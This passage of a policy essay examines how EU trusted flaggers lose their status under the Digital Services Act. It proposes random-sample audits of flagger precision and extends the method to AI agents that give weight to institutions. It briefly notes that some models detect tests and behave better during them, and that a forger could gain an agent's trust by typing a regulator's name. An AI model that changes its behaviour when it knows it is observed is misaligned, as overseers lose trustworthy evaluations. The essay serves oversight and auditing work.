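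2. The coordinator considers whether it has legitimate reasons to investigate. If it opens an investigation, it suspends the status until the investigation ends.
3. The coordinator investigates without undue delay. The Act sets no deadline in days.
4. If the coordinator intends to revoke the status, it tells the flagger what it found and lets the flagger respond.
5. The coordinator revokes the status if the flagger no longer meets the conditions for it. Otherwise the flagger gets its priority back.

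A coordinator can also investigate on its own initiative or after a tip from someone else. Article 22 provides for suspension only during investigations prompted by a platform's report.

The flagger therefore loses its priority before it can defend itself. This is tolerable because priority is a weak privilege, and a suspended hotline can still send ordinary notices. Immediate suspension is more urgent for a stronger privilege, because each further mistake does more harm. If a rights holder can block websites without any check, as in Italy, thousands of site owners could lose their visitors before a hearing takes place.

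The procedure relies heavily on platforms, whose incentives are poor. A platform won't discover errors in a flagger's notices if it obeys them without reading them, and it could present every disagreement with a flagger it dislikes as an inaccuracy. The coordinator therefore has to examine the reported items directly, whatever the platform decided about them.

Article 23 lets platforms themselves act against people and organisations that keep sending baseless notices. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the rule, and a research paper for the German Bundestag lists it among the consequences that trusted flaggers face for misuse.

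| | Article 22 | Article 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The coordinator that awarded the status | The platform |
| Ground | Many imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, or conditions no longer met | Frequent notices that are "manifestly unfounded" |
| Before the sanction | Suspension needs grounds for an investigation, revocation needs a hearing | A warning |
| Effect | No priority on any platform in the EU | This platform stops processing the sender's notices for a reasonable period |

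A notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson can see that it is wrong without any real analysis. A French police unit once sent a notice calling a library's main book page terrorist propaganda, which would probably qualify. A notice that is mistaken about whether an insult is criminal would not.

Before suspending a sender, the platform must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of the total, how serious the misuse was and, if possible, the sender's intention. The share matters because some flaggers send far more notices than others. Twenty unfounded notices would be 31 per cent of the 64 that Rat auf Draht sent in 2025, but less than 0.1 per cent of Point de Contact's 29,640.

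### No known withdrawal, and an expiry date in Ireland

No news outlet seems to have reported the suspension or revocation of a trusted flagger's status by early December 2026, and the public list might not show one either. The Act requires coordinators to tell the Commission about suspensions and revocations, and the Commission to publish them. But in April 2026 the Commission's list gave only the date of each award and had no column for suspended or revoked status, so a flagger that lost its status could just have been removed from the list.

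The apparent absence of withdrawals is weak evidence that flaggers are accurate. The oldest award on the list dates from March 2024 and most are much more recent, so coordinators have had little time to act. Platforms may also not be reporting problems.

Coordinators do turn applicants away. In December 2024 the French coordinator, Arcom, refused the status to La Team Moore, an association that creates profiles of fictitious children to expose adults who approach them online. The association sued and lost before France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2025). The court accepted that the association builds case files for prosecutors, but found that it had no significant experience of reporting illegal content to platforms. The court's reasoning would also suit a review of an existing flagger, because it requires competence at the exact task the privilege covers.

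The Irish coordinator gave the status for three years to the Jewish Representative Council of Ireland, the Irish Music Rights Organisation and the Irish Internet Hotline, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*. Article 22 sets no term, and the Global Network Initiative describes the status as indefinite. The Initiative warns that a dormant or repurposed organisation could keep its privilege long after the reasons for it have gone, and wants flaggers with government links to reapply every two years.

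With an expiry date, a review takes place without a complaint, and the flagger has to show that it still qualifies, whereas under the revocation procedure the coordinator has to show that it doesn't. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, also publishes an account of the evidence behind an award, such as its *Information Note Central Bank of Ireland* (2025), which a later reviewer can use for comparison. But renewal takes work, and one flagger's staff spent more than 200 hours on its first application. If the coordinator only reads the same kind of paperwork again, it will also miss a flagger whose procedures look excellent but whose notices are often wrong.

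### The records an auditor has

Flaggers' annual reports give removal rates but not precision, the share of notices that were correct. The Commission's draft guidelines would improve the reports with a template for listing each notice, the law it relied on, the platform's action and whether the platform disputed the notice. An auditor could sample notices from this list but would still need to see the reported items.

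The other main record is the public database of statements of reasons, the explanations that platforms must give users when they restrict content. Platforms must send each statement to the database without undue delay, with personal data removed. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports for the same months. Those reports were the first to follow a common EU template. The two sources should agree on how many restrictions followed trusted flaggers' notices.

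| Platform | Platform's own report | Public database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,116 | 809 |
| X | 922 | None |
| Instagram | 476 | 208 |
| Snapchat | 407 | 390 |
| Pinterest | 362 | None |
| TikTok | 120 | 163 |
| YouTube | 84 | 1 |
| Total | 3,487 | 1,571 |

LinkedIn, the eighth platform, recorded none of these restrictions in either the database or its own reports. Overall, the database contains fewer than half as many as the platforms' own reports. Someone using the database to audit YouTube's treatment of trusted flaggers would have only one case to study.

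The counts in the platforms' own reports may also be too low. TikTok's count for the first half of 2025 was far below the number of notices that e-Enfance alone sent it that year, and notices arriving later in the year cannot explain the gap. Even if the other eight services in e-Enfance's figures removed everything e-Enfance reported to them, TikTok must have removed at least 419 items over the year, yet TikTok lists only 120 actions for the second half. It may have recorded the rest as ordinary notices or as its own decisions.

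The database has other faults. X submitted almost no statements in the first 56 days of the period, and then took a median of 31 days to file each one. It classed nearly all of its 218,000 statements as concerning synthetic media. It also recorded almost every decision as made without automation and on the day the user posted the item, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. TikTok filed no statements on 36 days.

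An earlier paper, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025), found similar problems. Platforms seldom explained why they considered an item illegal, and Snapchat recorded notices from "Trusted Flaggers" before the EU status existed, apparently because it had its own programme with the same name.

They propose that an auditor first compare a platform's report with its database entries, as in the table, and then compare those entries with the platform's actual content, which regulators and approved researchers can request under Article 40 of the Act. The first comparison only tests whether the platform's two accounts match, so an auditor needs the content to check whether a flagger was right.

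An auditor could not calculate precision even from a flawless database. Its entries describe a restriction but do not identify the post, so nobody can use them to check whether the post was illegal. It also contains no refusals, because a platform does not have to provide a statement of reasons for a post it leaves up.

### What the consultation responses asked for

The draft guidelines would have platforms assess a flagger's notices in detail before reporting a problem to the coordinator. The German internet industry association eco, which has about 1,000 member companies, objects to this in its *Position Paper on the Commission Draft Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026). It thinks a platform should only have to submit substantial evidence, and the coordinator should do the detailed assessment. Eco also runs a hotline for illegal content, so it knows both sides of the procedure.

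Its proposal would make platforms more likely to report problems, but a report can lead to a suspension before the flagger gets a hearing. In a sensible compromise, the platform would send the coordinator the disputed notices, the reported items and its own decisions, and the coordinator would look at a sample before opening an investigation. This would spare the platform from writing an analysis and prevent a bare accusation from triggering a suspension.

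Eco would also let coordinators ask whether an applicant's notices do disproportionate damage to lawful content and whether it sends them to the company best placed to act. Asking both questions would have helped in Italy, where rights holders blocked shared internet addresses.

BVDW wants the Commission to notify platforms automatically when a flagger gains, loses or changes its status, which neither the Act nor the draft requires. This proposal is clearly right, because a platform that doesn't know about a revocation will keep giving the flagger's notices priority. BVDW also asks that the duty to give priority begin only when the flagger appears in the public database. And it would judge platforms' speed by their median response time instead of the average, which a few complex cases can distort.

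Both industry groups resist measures that would help auditors. The draft suggests that platforms let flaggers look up information about their past notices, preferably in machine-readable form. BVDW says this would shift the flaggers' reporting duty onto platforms and should be voluntary. Eco sees no legal basis for requiring an automated interface for sending notices and retrieving information. They may be right about the law, but TikTok gives flaggers no reference numbers, and a four-person hotline can hardly list every notice and its outcome without the platform's data.

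EFF and ARTICLE 19 want the guidelines to acknowledge that platforms may check trusted flaggers' notices less thoroughly, and they warn against assuming that content illegal in one member state is illegal in another. They propose nothing about suspension or revocation, but their request to protect non-governmental flaggers from abusive campaigns is relevant to both, because a campaign could flood a coordinator with complaints to get a flagger investigated.

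The Global Network Initiative asks for platforms to publish the shares of notices they accept and reject, with separate figures for flaggers with and without government links. This would make unusual deference to the state easier to spot, but it would not show which notices were correct.

### An audit that measures precision

The coordinator, or an auditor it appoints, should draw a random sample from all the notices a flagger sent in a year, including those that platforms refused or ignored. The sample should be random because a flagger would pick its good notices and platforms could pick the ones they dispute. Platforms would have to keep secure copies of the material they remove until the audit is done. Reviewers of child abuse images would have to come from bodies that may lawfully view them.

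The reviewers should not know who sent a notice or what the platform decided. The auditor should mix in posts that the public reported and posts that nobody reported, since reviewers who know that every item comes from an expert flagger will expect to find crimes. At least two lawyers should independently judge each item under the law the notice cites.

If the reviewers consider a removed item lawful, the platform should tell the person who posted it that a trusted flagger's notice led to the removal, and restore it unless it breaks the platform's own rules. The auditor should also invite that person to comment, because a photographer, for example, may have written permission that reviewers can't see in the picture.

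**Sample size.** If 59 randomly chosen notices from a flagger are all correct, the coordinator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the flagger's notices are wrong. If 5 per cent were wrong, the chance of all 59 being correct would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. In general, to rule out an error rate of e or more with the same confidence, the auditor needs n randomly chosen notices to all be correct, where (1 − e)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

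| Error rate to rule out | Correct notices needed in a row |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The test is strict, because 70 per cent of flaggers that err in only 2 per cent of cases would make at least one mistake in 59 notices and fail. Failure shows only that the auditor has to check more notices. With one error, for example, the flagger needs 92 correct notices out of 93 to support the same conclusion.

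Suppose the auditor finds 10 errors in 100 notices. The best estimate of the error rate is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent range runs from about 5 to 18 per cent. With 40 errors in 400 notices, the estimate is the same but the range is roughly half as wide, from about 7 to 13 per cent.

A coordinator with a 5 per cent limit could renew the status when the whole range is below the limit, open revocation proceedings when the whole range is above it, and otherwise sample more notices. Ten errors in 100 would be a borderline case, while 20 in 100 would give a range of about 13 to 29 per cent, well above the limit. The limit should depend on the privilege, because a flagger whose notices are only read sooner can be allowed a higher error rate than one whose notices take effect unchecked.

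**Separate fields.** An overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one field. If a flagger sends 900 notices about banned symbols, of which 1 per cent are wrong, and 100 about insults, of which 40 per cent are wrong, it makes 49 errors in 1,000 notices. That is a rate of 4.9 per cent, just within the limit. A random sample of 59 would contain only about six notices about insults. The auditor should therefore sample each field separately, and the coordinator should be able to withdraw the status for insults alone.

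A random sample can easily miss rare but very harmful mistakes. In Italy, 131 of 10,918 blocked IP addresses accounted for nearly all the damage that researchers found to sites unrelated to streaming. A random sample of 59 blocked addresses would have had a 49 per cent chance of missing all 131. An auditor should therefore also check every notice that could affect many people at once, but exclude those results from the error rate because they are not a random sample.

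### Small flaggers

An audit can burden the organisations that have the least money. If a test needs 59 notices, a helpline that sends 64 a year would have to hand over nearly all of them, while Point de Contact would hand over 0.2 per cent of its own. If the helpline has to answer questions about each notice, it may decide that the status isn't worth the trouble.

The best reply is to check more notices from flaggers that send more of them or whose errors can do more harm. An error rate of 5 per cent means about three wrong notices a year from the helpline and almost 1,500 from an organisation as busy as Point de Contact. The coordinator can accept more uncertainty about the helpline because the same error rate produces far fewer wrong notices. It might check 14 of the helpline's notices a year, which is enough to rule out an error rate of 20 per cent if all are correct, and combine the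 results over several years. It should still look more closely at a small flagger whose notices can do great damage, for example by getting people's accounts closed.

The coordinator should also carry out the audit and pay for it. A full sample of 59 notices from each of the 90 flaggers that Jahangir counts would total 5,310 notices a year. If three lawyers each spent 20 minutes on every notice, the review would take 5,310 hours, or about three full-time jobs for the whole EU. Separate samples for each field would multiply the cost, but 22 national regulators could still afford it. Such an audit is feasible because trusted flaggers send only a tiny share of all notices.

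### Auditing an AI system's privilege

An AI company that gives extra weight to institutions can audit the privilege in more detail than a platform can, because the company can rerun a decision without the institution's name.

Auditing first requires a log. For every message that claims to come from an institution, the furniture retailer's agent should record the sender's verified status, the field that status covers, what the agent did and what other evidence it had. If the agent stopped selling the stuffed bear, the log should show whether it did so because of the regulator's status or because two parents had written that an eye came off. The agent's own explanation is not enough, because the sources models say they trust often differ from the ones they act on.

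To find out how the regulator's status affected the agent's actions, the developer can replay each message to a copy of the agent that cannot take real actions, once with the regulator's verified label and once without it. When it removes the label, it should also remove the regulator's name and letterhead from the text but keep evidence such as a laboratory result. Agents do not always act the same way twice, so each version needs several runs. Reviewers who do not know the sender then decide whether the claim in the message was true. The figures below are invented.

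| What the agent does | Messages | Claim true |
|---|---|---|
| Acts with or without the label | 90 | 88 |
| Acts only with the label | 60 | 45 |
| Does not act either way | 50 | 10 |

With the label, the agent acts on 150 messages, of which 133 (89 per cent) are true. It would have acted on 90 of them without the label, so the privilege accounts for only the other 60, of which 45 (75 per cent) are true. That 75 per cent is well above the 10 per cent threshold in the earlier example for hiding a suspected child abuse picture for a few hours, but below the 80 per cent threshold for hiding a political post before an election. With only 60 such messages, however, the underlying rate could be between about 63 and 84 per cent, so the developer should test more before it changes the rule for political posts.

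A further run should include the regulator's name in the text without a verified label. If the agent still treats the message as official, a forger can obtain the privilege by typing the name. The developer could also substitute the name of a consumer group with an equally good record, to check whether the agent gives governments more weight without good reason. Replays are limited, though, because some recent models detect tests and may behave better than usual during them.

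**Revocation in running agents.** A developer can withdraw a privilege quickly only if it keeps the list of institutions outside the model. If training has taught the model to trust a particular regulator, every copy will continue to do so until the developer retrains the model, even if the regulator is removed from the list. An agent should check an institution's status when a message arrives and again before acting on it. If an agent pauses after a regulator's warning arrives at 9 p.m. and the regulator loses its status at 11 p.m., the agent should not rely on that status to extend the pause at midnight. The status may also be recorded in the agent's notes or in instructions it has given to other agents, so those need the same check.

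The developer can rehearse withdrawing the privilege with an invented institution. In a closed test, it grants the institution the privilege, revokes it while hundreds of agents are in the middle of tasks, and measures how long the last agent takes to stop relying on it.

**Past actions.** Article 22 does not require platforms to reconsider what they removed before a flagger lost its status. An AI developer should reconsider these actions, because it can use its logs to identify which ones depended on the status. Suppose agents in 40 shops stopped selling products at the request of an institution that has since lost its privilege for inaccuracy. If the logs show independent evidence for 33 of these decisions, those can stand for now. The shops should review the other seven, starting with those that do the most damage, and tell the manufacturers. If an agent disclosed a customer's address,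 a review cannot undo that, so the people affected need a warning at once.

**Auditing the developer.** A developer that examines its own privilege has an interest in a good result, and such results can mean little, as platforms' reports on their own moderation show. The Act requires the largest platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation, and Trujillo and colleagues found that most reported nearly perfect scores. YouTube, however, reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content, which would mean that its systems catch fewer than two in every 1,000 items that break the rules. Either the systems are useless or YouTube calculated something other than recall, and readers can't tell which from the published number alone.

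An outside auditor should therefore choose the messages, run the replays and publish the totals, using logs that the developer cannot alter. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year, and OpenAI will have to do the same because ChatGPT has been designated under the Act. But such an audit checks compliance with the Act, so it may not cover a privilege that the company granted voluntarily. If it doesn't, the company would have to commission that part itself or wait for a law requiring it.

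The auditor should also have no privilege of its own to protect. A government body that can ask a developer to restrict a model should not be the only judge of how the developer responds to government requests. That body could examine the classified part of a case, while an independent auditor counts all government requests and checks that each had a legal basis and an end date.
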